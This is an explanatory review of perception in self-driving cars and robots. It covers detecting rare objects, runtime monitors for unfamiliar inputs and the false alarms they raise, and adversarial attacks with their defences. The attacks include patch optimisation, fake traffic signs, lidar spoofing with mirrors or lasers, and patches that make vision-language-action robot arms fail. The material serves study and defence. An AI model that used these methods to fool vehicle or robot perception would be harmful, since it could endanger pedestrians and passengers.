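### What larger models have changed

Scores for rare classes on nuScenes have improved a lot since 2022, mostly because researchers have added stronger image models. These are the strict scores for four of the detectors:

| Detector | Sensors | Common classes | Rare classes | Adults | Children |
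|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (2022) | Lidar | 76.4 | 3.5 | 86.3 | 0.1 |
| CenterPoint with camera filter (2022) | Lidar and cameras | 77.1 | 9.4 | 86.6 | 5.3 |
| FOMO-3D (2026) | Lidar and cameras | 79.9 | 27.6 | 90.7 | 29.8 |
| Late fusion (2026 revision) | Lidar and cameras | 80.7 | 29.2 | 89.2 | 32.1 |

Peri and colleagues' camera filter (second row) keeps a lidar box only if a camera detector has found something nearby.

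FOMO-3D uses OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector whose training drew on more than 10 billion image-text pairs. Yang and colleagues gave it descriptions such as "a child" and "a stroller", then combined its boxes with lidar data. When they replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on driving images, the rare-class score fell from 27.6 to 12.2, while the common-class score stayed at about 80. The two detectors also differ in design, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.

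The late-fusion system in the last row, by Ma and colleagues, runs a lidar detector and a camera detector separately, then matches their boxes on the camera image. When the detectors disagree about a label, the system takes the position from the lidar detector and the class from the camera detector. Training the camera detector on additional images raised the rare-class score from 16.9 to 23.5 but the common-class score by only one point.

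The late-fusion system didn't need an open-vocabulary detector to get this result. Its best camera detector was Co-DINO, which has a fixed class list. With Co-DINO, the system scored 29.2 on rare classes, compared with 26.0 with the open-vocabulary Grounding DINO. Newer detectors aren't necessarily better on rare classes. Ma and colleagues also tested CCF, a 2026 detector, which scored 79.8 on common classes but only 9.2 on rare ones.

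Cars without lidar are worse at detecting rare objects. Vo and colleagues trained a camera-only detector to imitate CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This raised the rare-class score from 3.2 to 6.0 but lowered the common-class score from 53.3 to 50.9. A stronger pre-trained image network brought the rare-class score to 20.8.

These results suggest that broader training has partly made up for the shortage of examples. But recognition is still the main weakness. When Ma and colleagues replaced their camera detector's output with perfect hand-drawn boxes and labels, the rare-class score rose from 29.2 to 73.6. The lidar detector had evidently located many of the rare objects, but the system failed to identify them. The system also discards any camera detection without a matching lidar box, so it can lose a partly hidden object that the camera detector found.

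Open-vocabulary detectors are less restricted by a fixed class list, but someone still has to describe the objects to look for. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gave OWL-ViT, an earlier relative of OWLv2, prompts for unusual scenes, including one for a buckboard wagon on a public road. An engineer who hadn't thought of wagons would not have written that prompt. FOMO-3D can output only the nuScenes classes, even though one of its components accepts any description.

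Broad descriptions can cause false alarms. OWLv2 produced so many for debris and barriers that Yang and colleagues left both out of its prompts. They also found that the model may not classify objects the way the dataset does, for example when distinguishing trucks from trailers. They suggest further training on driving data, which could cause the model to lose some of its general knowledge. *Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception* (2026) recommends still using written descriptions during this training to preserve that knowledge.

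FOMO-3D is also too slow to run in real time. The late-fusion system takes 360 milliseconds per frame with its two detectors running in parallel, and a car at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) travels almost 5 metres in that time.

Engineers can use large models to prepare a car's training data, even if the car can't run those models itself. Yang and colleagues suggest using FOMO-3D to label recorded drives. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) describes how to search recordings for rare objects with a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates artificial camera and lidar examples of rare objects and checks them before training, which improved rare-class detection on two datasets. Hand-drawn boxes may not even be necessary, since the detector in *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative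 Captions* (2026) learned without them and can find objects in Waymo's public dataset from written descriptions.

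## Can a robot tell that it is seeing something unfamiliar?

A robot often can, but with many false alarms. Engineers can add a runtime monitor for perception, which is software that scores how unfamiliar each input looks as the robot operates and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The best monitors find most of the strange objects in road benchmarks, but such objects are so rare on real roads that even a good monitor's alarms would mostly be false.

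### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability that a classifier gives to its top class:

maximum softmax probability = e^(highest raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

A low probability for the network's top label suggests an unfamiliar input. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this method but warned that the probability is a misleading measure of confidence on its own. For instance, the deer in the previous section was labeled a bicycle with 84% probability.

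Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that depends on how large the raw scores are, as well as on the differences between them. In its simplest form:

energy = −ln(sum of e^(raw score) over all classes)

Training tends to give familiar inputs low energy, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar one. Suppose the same classifier, which knows only bicycles, pedestrians and cars, gives a real bicycle higher raw scores than the deer:

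| Input | Raw scores | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 10, 8, 7 | 0.84 | −10.17 |
| Deer | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | −3.17 |

For the deer, e³ + e¹ + e⁰ is 23.8. The maximum softmax probability is 20.1 ÷ 23.8 = 0.84, and the energy is −ln(23.8) = −3.17. An energy threshold of −5 would flag the deer and pass the bicycle, but no softmax threshold could separate them.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pair among real images. A network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave one of those photographs a probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. Their energies differed more, at −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, softmax accepted 51% of the unfamiliar ones and energy accepted 33%.

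On roads, energy can do worse than softmax. Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, compared several scores on Lost and Found, a set of recordings of objects placed on German roads. At the threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels, energy wrongly flagged 79% of the other pixels and softmax flagged 56%. The highest raw score alone did better than both, at 36%.

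### Distance from the training data

Before a network chooses a class, it converts each part of an image into a list of numbers called features. Engineers can record the features of the training examples and measure how far a new input lies from them. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes two common ways to measure this. One uses the distance to a nearby training example, such as the tenth nearest. The other, Mahalanobis distance, uses the distance to a class's average and adjusts for how much the class normally varies. If bicycles have a standard deviation of 4 on one feature and 0.5 on another, a difference of 2 from the average is only half a standard deviation on the first feature but four on the second.

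These methods work only if the network gives unfamiliar objects different features from familiar ones. A small driving network may not, so newer monitors often use features from large general-purpose image models. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each region's features are for every known class, then averages the results into one score per object. It also cancels alarms in areas that a second model classifies as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. In one example, this removed a false alarm caused by a drawing on the road. The same step could hide a real obstacle if the second model misclassified it as road.

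### Training with strange objects

Engineers can also show a network examples of unfamiliar things during training, a method called outlier exposure. When Liu and colleagues did this with energy scores, the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones fell from 33% to 3%.

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) made their own examples of unfamiliar objects. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to paint them into street photographs. The generator sometimes painted another car when prompted for a penguin, so they checked the results with an open-vocabulary detector. They then trained an ordinary detector with one extra class for everything unfamiliar.

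The test photographs contained 557 strange objects on roads. A detector trained without the painted objects found 142 of the strange ones, even when a box in the right place counted regardless of its label. When trained with the painted objects, it found 474, but its false alarms rose from 144 to 471 and its average precision on ordinary objects fell slightly, from 42.2 to 40.6.

Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that synthetic images with pasted-in objects train networks to look for odd textures and overlook ordinary objects in dangerous places. A traffic cone, for example, is harmless beside the road but may be a hazard in the middle of a lane. The researchers made over 6,000 training images by moving ordinary background objects onto the road. The resulting monitor was worse at detecting very small, isolated obstacles, which they attribute to its reliance on the layout of the scene.

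### How researchers score monitors

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots, for every threshold, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a monitor catches against the share of ordinary ones it wrongly flags. The area under this curve, AUROC, is the chance that the monitor gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect monitor gives 100%.

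The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, measures a monitor's false alarms at a single threshold. For example, in a test with 100 unfamiliar frames (single images or scans) and 1,000 ordinary ones, researchers lower the threshold until the monitor flags 95 of the unfamiliar frames. If it also flags 50 ordinary frames, its FPR95 is 5%. Liu and colleagues instead fixed the share of ordinary images accepted, so their percentages are not comparable with FPR95 on road benchmarks.

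Unlike AUROC and FPR95, average precision (AP) depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, because it measures what share of the flagged inputs are really unfamiliar. A table in *OoDDINO* (2025) lists Mahalanobis distance with an AUROC of 97% but an AP of only 27% on street photographs with strange objects added.

### Results on road benchmarks

SegmentMeIfYouCan, a widely used benchmark, scores methods pixel by pixel. Its anomaly track has strange objects of any size, anywhere in the scene, and its obstacle track has mostly small objects on the road, some of them at night or in bad weather. In 2022, a method called PEBAL scored an average precision of 49 on the anomaly track and 5 on the obstacle track. In Mu and colleagues' comparison from July 2026, LARAD led the anomaly track and MultiShiftSeg led the obstacle track. Delić and colleagues reported a new best result on the obstacle track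 in September.

*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabelled these images and a third set, Fishyscapes Lost and Found, so that each object counts separately. This matters because large objects dominate pixel scores. If one obstacle covers 9,900 pixels and another covers 100, a monitor that finds only the larger one detects 99% of the obstacle pixels but half of the obstacles.

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) gave lidar its own benchmark, a set of recordings with every anomalous point labelled. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists buckets, chairs and surfboards among the benchmark's anomalous objects. The best result comes from *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026), which added camera images to a lidar monitor.

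| Benchmark | Unit scored | System | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | Pixels | LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Pixels | MultiShiftSeg | 95.3 | 0.07% |
| OoDIS, obstacles | Boxes | Ilyas and colleagues | 57.6 | n/a |
| OoDIS, Fishyscapes | Boxes | Ilyas and colleagues | 39.2 | n/a |
| OoDIS, anomalies | Boxes | Ilyas and colleagues | 29.4 | n/a |
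| STU | Lidar points | ReinSeg | 35.7 | 10.6% |

The OoDIS scores are lower partly because OoDIS scoring requires accurate boxes. On obstacles, AP rises from 57.6 to 87.5 if an overlap (IoU) of 0.5 counts as a match. On the anomaly images it rises only to 37.3, because some of them show flocks of sheep and the system has to draw a box around each animal.

High scores on these benchmarks don't show that a monitor would flag a child the detector had missed. People count as a familiar class in them, so a monitor that flagged a child would usually lose points. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues criticise the original Lost and Found labels for including some children among the anomalies.

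### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of ordinary ones, and one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A million frames would give:

| Frames | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about one in 527. At ten frames a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag no more than about one in 10,500 ordinary frames.

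The STU results show the same problem in real recordings. Of 193.9 million lidar points, 87,499 belonged to anomalies. When set to catch 95% of those, Zhang and colleagues' monitor also flagged 20.55 million ordinary points, about 247 for every anomalous point it caught. The earlier monitor they built on had flagged 67.5 million ordinary points. Many of these points probably lie together on the same patches of road, so the number of separate alarms would be much smaller.

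Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain so many strange objects. In SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, these objects cover about 14% of the pixels, far more than on an ordinary drive.

### Waiting for a second look

A monitor can track each suspicious object and raise an alarm only if it flags the object in several frames in a row. If errors were independent, a monitor that required three flags in a row would catch 0.95³, or 86%, of unfamiliar objects that stayed in view. The false-alarm rate would fall to 0.05³, or one in 8,000, and about two alarms in five would be real.

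But false alarms tend to repeat, because a puddle that looks strange in one frame will probably look strange in the next. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of recurring in the following frame, 3.2% of ordinary three-frame sequences still trigger an alarm, and only about one alarm in 370 is real. Waiting for two more frames also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) travels 2.7 metres.

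Rai and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps a memory of earlier frames. Its FPR95 on Lost and Found was 6%, compared with 23% for the best single-image method. But it scored only 15 out of 100 for marking out individual obstacles, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, while the best single-image method scored 47. They also built the monitor on SAM 2, a general-purpose model trained on millions of object outlines, so memory may not explain all of the drop in FPR95.

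### Ignoring what the robot won't hit

A monitor can also ignore strange things that are outside the robot's path. In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) draw an outline around the road and look inside it for gaps, where the network did not recognise the road. They then compare each gap with descriptions of familiar objects and keep only the gaps that match none.

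Suppose one frame in 10,000 has an unfamiliar object in the car's path, and 98% of false alarms come from outside the path. Ignoring everything outside the path cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%, so about one alarm in 12 is real.

The improvement depends on where the false alarms are. In Zhang and colleagues' results, 19.84 million of the 20.55 million wrongly flagged points were on the road surface, so ignoring everything off the road would remove less than 4% of them. To remove more, a monitor would have to concentrate on the strip that the car is about to drive over, and it would then ignore a deer on the verge until the deer stepped into the car's path.

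Some newer tests include relevance in their scoring. *DriveOSS* (2026) counts an unknown object as an anomaly only if it could cause a collision or obstruct navigation, and labels distant benches and bins separately. For robot arms, *PATCH* (2026) counts an alarm as correct only when a lasting obstruction blocks the task. An alarm about an irrelevant change, or about something that soon moves away, counts as false.

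### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A monitor that scores only the detector's boxes can't help when the detector draws no box. Class-agnostic detection can, and a robot can do it in several ways:

| Method | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar clustering | Removes the ground and groups the remaining points | Flat, distant, very dark or transparent objects |
| Depth from cameras | Estimates distances and looks for surfaces that rise from the road | Objects in darkness or glare, or with blank surfaces |
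| Occupancy prediction | A network divides space into small cubes and predicts which are occupied | Objects smaller than a cube, or unlike its training data |

Any of these methods can find a fallen ladder, or a child whom the detector has labelled a traffic cone. Lidar clustering has the advantage of being able to use simple geometric rules, which don't require training on similar objects. In the CODA tests described earlier, it found far more of the large objects than a standard camera detector did, but still missed more than half of them.

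Occupancy prediction can also estimate what is hidden behind other objects, but it relies on a trained network. Most versions predict a class for each cube of space as well as whether it is occupied. *ProOOD* (2026) links these versions' difficulty in flagging unknown objects to overconfidence about rare classes. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) adds a score for unknown objects and tests it on driving scenes with artificial anomalies.

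None of these methods reveals whether an object is harmless. A robot that filters out small shapes to avoid stopping for plastic bags may drive into a brick. Some dangers also take up no unusual space. A burning car has much the same shape as a parked one, and a pothole is a gap where the robot expected a surface.

### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm a needless response would do. If one alarm in 527 is real, braking hard at every alarm makes sense only if braking for a real hazard prevents, on average, more than 526 times as much harm as a needless stop causes. Easing off the accelerator does so little harm that a much weaker alarm can justify it. A car could begin by slowing slightly and leaving more room while it checks the object with another sensor. If the evidence grows stronger, it could change lanes, brake,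 or pull over and ask a remote operator for help.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured whether acting on alarms helps simulated robot arms. They saved each simulation at regular intervals and replayed it from those points with different responses, 128,340 times in all. In one group of 66 failed attempts, 14 had a moment from which the robot could probably still have succeeded by carrying on. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also try a scripted recovery, in which it paused, released its grip if necessary, and backed away. In some other groups, the recovery did worse than carrying on.

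They also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if it responds to every alarm by stopping and starting again:

break-even false-alarm rate = (failures ÷ successes) × (cost saved per failure ÷ cost per false alarm)

In the same experiment, 13.7% of attempts failed, or 0.159 failures for every success. Stopping a failing attempt at once saved 0.23 units, where one unit is the penalty for a reset. A false alarm lost about 1.30 units, because the robot had to reset and try again. Even a monitor that catches every failure immediately would therefore break even only if it raised false alarms on 0.159 × 0.23 ÷ 1.30, or about 2.8%, of the attempts that would have succeeded.

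One real monitor was set to raise false alarms in 5% of successful attempts but raised them in 7.25% of new successful attempts. Acting on its alarms cost more than ignoring them. Another monitor reduced costs in some tests where failures were more common.

The 2.8% limit doesn't apply to cars, because the robots in these simulations failed only by running out of time. Hitting a child is far worse than failing to grasp an object, so many more false alarms would be justified to prevent it. But a needless stop on a motorway can also kill someone, which is a reason to allow fewer.

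Stopping is a reasonable default for a slow warehouse robot, but a car that stops on a level crossing or just past a blind bend may put itself in more danger. A delivery robot that stops halfway across a street is still in traffic, and a humanoid that stops on a staircase still has to keep its balance. These robots also need somewhere safe to go, so their planners should keep an escape route available before the robot detects anything unfamiliar. A remote operator can help choose the route, but the robot has to stay safe on its own until the operator responds.

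## How do adversarial inputs fool perception, and what stops them?

An attacker searches for a change to the input that raises a model's loss as much as possible within some limit, such as the size of a sticker. Such changes often fool individual detectors but fool complete cars less often, because a car usually combines many frames, and sometimes several sensors, before it acts. Robot arms that turn camera images directly into movements have less of this protection, and printed patches have made them fail at most of their tasks.

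### Training in reverse

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss:

adversarial change = the δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original image, δ (delta) is the change, f is the network, y is the correct answer and L is the loss. The limit ε (epsilon) keeps every pixel close to its original value, so a person may not notice the change.

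Many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a simple pedestrian classifier takes 10,000 pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), multiplies each by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02, and adds up the results. For one picture of a pedestrian the total is 2, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability of 88%. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, or about 5 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image. Darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights lowers the total by:

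10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 4

The total is now −2, which puts the probability of a pedestrian at 12%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only 0.04. A classifier can therefore be robust to sensor noise and still be easy to attack.

Deep networks often behave enough like linear models for the same approach to work when the input changes only slightly. An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights and can use them to calculate how to change each pixel. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, but can estimate the right changes from many trials, or compute the attack on a different network and test whether it also works on the target.

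An attacker at the roadside cannot adjust every pixel in a car's camera image, so most physical attacks use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers a small part of the scene but can contain any colours.

### Why physical attacks are harder

A patch computed for one photograph may stop working as soon as the camera moves. The pattern shrinks with distance and distorts when the camera sees it from the side, and its colours change between sun and shade. Researchers therefore look for a patch that works on average across many conditions:

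physical patch = the p that maximises the average of L(f(t(x, p)), y) over many conditions t

Each condition t specifies the distance, angle and lighting with which the patch p appears in the scene x. A patch made to work in every condition is usually less effective in any one of them than a patch made for that condition alone.

Distance is a particular problem because it removes detail. An object's width in an image, in pixels, is its real width times the camera's focal length in pixels, divided by its distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide covers 75 pixels at 10 metres but only 25 at 30 metres, too few to show a fine pattern.

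Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that lighting could determine whether an attack worked, even in a simulator. They put patches on a virtual road to make a self-driving car stop. A patch designed to account for the simulator's lighting stopped the car in all three trials, but one designed without regard to lighting did not stop it. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) lists clutter, motion blur and stronger perspective distortion as further reasons attacks weaken between simulated and real scenes.

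### The first physical attacks

Early physical attacks targeted road signs. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that a few stickers could make a classifier misread a stop sign. Other researchers soon hid people from a camera detector, first with a printed board held at the waist and then with a patterned T-shirt. In 2019, Yulong Cao and colleagues described specially shaped objects that lidar detectors failed to recognise.

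In most of this work, researchers attacked models they had downloaded. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, in which altered signs fooled a car on real roads.

### Why a fooled detector may not mean a fooled car

Early studies usually measured the share of video frames in which an attack worked. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) checked what such results meant for a whole driving system. They printed stop signs altered by five published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and recorded how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then applied those miss rates to a simulated car that also had a tracker, a planner and a controller.

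The attacks hid the sign in between 5% and 71% of frames, averaged over distance. But none made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

The tracker explains much of this, because it drops an object only after the detector misses it a set number of times in a row. The researchers tried settings from 5 to 40 misses. If an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance of six misses in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53%, but the chance of 40 in a row is only 1.5%. The attacks were also weak near the distance at which the car had to brake. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to brake, and under one attack the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

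This protection depends on the attacker ignoring the rest of the car. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances at which a miss would affect braking, the rate at which the car ran the stop sign rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Success also depended on the car's tracker and braking settings. Across several of these settings, one of the original attacks succeeded in about 18% of runs and its redesigned version in about 98%.

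The attacks caused more failures with pedestrians than with stop signs. The original T-shirt attack led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned one in 82%. The researchers added the T-shirt patterns to video digitally, so these figures leave out the effects of printing and creased fabric. The simulated car also had no lidar, and its detectors are now several generations old.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards a person holding a real patch. A small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, missed the person for more than two seconds, over the last 4 metres before contact. At ten frames a second, that is at least 20 misses in a row, enough for a tracker to drop the person if its limit is six missed frames, but not if its limit is 40. The detector did not control the brakes, so the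 test doesn't show what a self-driving car would have done.

### Attacks on complete driving systems

Software downstream of the network can also override its output. Wong and colleagues attacked three driving systems from a public competition that rely on cameras and have no lidar. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three.

Patches meant to steer the car off course failed against both systems for which the researchers report results. In each, the patch changed the network's planned direction, but the car stayed in its lane. Both systems compare the network's plan with a GPS route and can use the route's direction if the two differ too much. With these rules switched off, the attack pushed the car out of its lane in one system. It still failed in the other, probably because of the controller that turns the plan into steering commands. A GPS route can show that a car is turning the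 wrong way, but it can't show that a stop is unnecessary.

Other tests have found large effects, but on recorded drives or in simulation, which don't show what would happen on a road. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test a patch against DiffusionDrive, a planner that generates a trajectory directly from sensor data. The patch raised the share of plans with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. In *AD²* (2026), two simulated driving systems lost up to 99% of their driving score under attacks that blurred the camera image, inserted ghost objects or added coloured stripes. Those attacks simulate interference with the camera itself, which requires more than a printed poster.

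### Tests on production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, is the broadest test of commercial sign recognition. It tested published attacks on four production cars, and only 2 of 30 combinations of attack and car function worked. Some attacks were completely reliable against one function of one system but not as reliable against the others.

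The researchers attribute much of this to memory. Many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory at least until the car has passed the sign's location, so an attack that hides a sign has to work in every frame. If it works in 95% of frames and the errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of working for 20 frames in a row. Memory helps an attack that fakes a sign, because the car may keep the fake sign in memory after a brief mistake.

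A later attack with fake signs did far better. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or advertising but that cars recognize as traffic signs (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). They drove two commercial cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario, clearing the cars' memory between drives. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The overall success rate was 97%.

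These results are compatible with the 2 in 30, because Ma, Wang and colleagues used a newer attack, tested only fake signs, and drove on a single sunny afternoon. They also counted an attack as successful when the sign appeared on the car's display, whether or not the car slowed down. They studied braking in a simulator, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs and older fake signs never did. The detector recognised their sign from 30 metres away and one of the older signs from about 15 metres.

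People often noticed that something was odd. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the new pictures contained a real sign, and 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

### Attacks on lidar

Some lidar attacks remove the points that class-agnostic detection needs, so this detection can no longer back up the camera. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes earlier work in which false laser signals removed almost all points across 80 degrees of a lidar's view, which is enough to erase a pedestrian from the scan. Its own experiment made a moving robot misjudge its position. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) notes that newer removal attacks don't need to match the timing of the lidar's pulses, which had been a major obstacle.

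Some attacks need no electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), flat mirrors redirected the lidar's laser beams, creating phantom obstacles or hiding real ones. The false readings disrupted Autoware's object detection and its map of occupied space, and caused hazardous driving.

Each of these attacks has to meet several conditions before anyone gets hurt. For object removal, according to *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks through to the car's behaviour, the attacker must interfere almost continuously while the car is close to a moving target, and the car must prioritise its lidar over its other sensors.

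### Attacks on robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle in the pot", and outputs a robot's movements. It often has no separate tracker or list of objects between the image and the movement, so an adversarial patch can affect the robot's behaviour immediately.

The clearest physical results come from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They mounted a printed patch 18 centimetres square in view of a robot arm running OpenVLA, an open-source model. In 50 trials of each task per condition, the patch reduced the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle of ranch dressing into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls.

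Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, and Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, ran larger tests in simulation. They also measured what happens when the patch is an ordinary picture or a random pattern:

| Study | Robot | Success with no patch | With an ordinary or random patch | With an adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues | Real arm, bottle task | 72% | n/a | 12% |
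| Wang, Han and colleagues | Real arm, tiger task | 58% | n/a | 8% |
| Han and colleagues | Simulated arm, OpenVLA | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14% |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | Simulated arm, FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | Simulated arm, LaWAM | 99% | 92.3% | 36.8% |

Any unfamiliar picture can confuse these robots. A random pattern caused more than half of the drop for FastWAM, a model that learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act, but only about a tenth for LaWAM, a similar model. Wang, Han and colleagues reported no physical trials with an ordinary printed picture, so some of the drop on their real arm may have come from having something new on the table.

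The attacks required different amounts of access to the target model. Liu, Lin and colleagues computed their patch entirely on FastWAM, so the LaWAM result shows that a patch can transfer to a model the attacker has never examined. Han and colleagues needed only the movements that OpenVLA produced in response to test images. When they had the model's weights as well, the robot failed every time. They also used their patch to turn the unwanted behaviour of a real arm on and off. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a patch made without access to the target model caused a real robot to fail in every run tested.

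These experiments counted failed tasks, which are only sometimes dangerous. An arm that freezes beside a child may do no harm, but one that swings in a new direction could hit the child. In one set of simulated tasks, most of the patches made by Wang, Han and colleagues changed the direction of the arm's intended movement by 30 to 60 degrees in the first frame after the patch appeared.

### Training on attacks

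Adversarial training prepares a network by attacking it throughout training. At each step, a program searches for a change that fools the current network, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image:

trained weights = the weights that minimise the average of (the highest L(f(x + δ), y) with |δᵢ| ≤ ε)

In the pedestrian example, the worst change lowers the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong cues over many weak ones. If the classifier reached the same total of 2 with just 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.2 or −0.2, the worst change would lower the total by 100 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4. The probability of a pedestrian would fall only from 88% to 83%.

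But the other 9,900 pixels also contained some information about whether a pedestrian was there, so a classifier that ignores them will make more mistakes on ordinary images. Adversarial training usually has this drawback. The search also makes training much slower. The protection is strongest against the kind of change used in training, so a network trained against faint changes to every pixel may still be fooled by a bright patch.

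### Filtering out patches

Engineers can instead clean up the image before it reaches the detector, but simple filters barely protected simulated robot arms. Wang, Han and colleagues' attack caused 81% of tasks to fail without a filter, 80% with blurring and 79% with compression.

Stronger filters can remove things the robot needs to see. Ma, Wang and colleagues tested several filters against their fake signs. NutNet, which looks for image regions unlike its training data, cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. NAPGuard, a milder filter, preserved 97% of real signs but let 83% of the attacks through.

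An attacker who knows about a filter can search for a patch that also gets past it, so tests with old attacks overstate how well a defence works. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues designed new attacks against thirteen published defences and broke all of them. Ma, Wang and colleagues found a gap in ContraNet, which checks whether an image's content matches its predicted label, without deliberately searching for a way past it. ContraNet caught their fake signs without text but missed those with text, even though people may not be able to read the text.

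### Certified defences

A certified defence has a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes two guarantees for classifiers. Certified recovery guarantees that no patch within the limits can change the label, while certified detection guarantees that the system will raise an alarm if one does.

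*DetectorGuard* (2021) provided the first such guarantee against patches that hide objects from a detector, but the guarantee didn't cover many objects. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) improved on it by running the detector on several versions of the image, each with a different part covered. Wherever the patch is, at least one version covers it completely. If the detector would still find the object in that version for every possible patch location, no pattern on the patch can hide the object.

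On VOC, a standard set of photographs, *ObjectSeeker* could certify 68% of objects against a square patch covering 1% of the image. It detected ordinary objects about as well as an unprotected detector, but it takes more computing power because it runs the detector many times per image.

The 68% applies only to patches far from the object. An attacker's T-shirt is on the person, so covering the shirt also covers much of the wearer. *DetectorGuard* describes patches on top of an object as extremely difficult to defend against, because they can cover its most recognisable part.

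The size limit matters mostly when the person is close. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square covering 1% of the area is 144 pixels wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pattern 40 centimetres wide exceeds that width only within about 2.8 metres of the camera. A guarantee that a patch cannot hide a person also does not prevent a patch from creating a phantom pedestrian.

Certified defences tend to score lower than uncertified ones in ordinary tests. *ODDR* (2023) compared two certified image classifiers with its own defence, which finds and suppresses unusual parts of an image. The *ODDR* defence classified 79.1% of attacked images correctly, compared with 35.0% and 31.0% for the certified classifiers. But that score applies only to the attacks tested, and a new attack could lower it.

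### Checking other sensors and earlier frames

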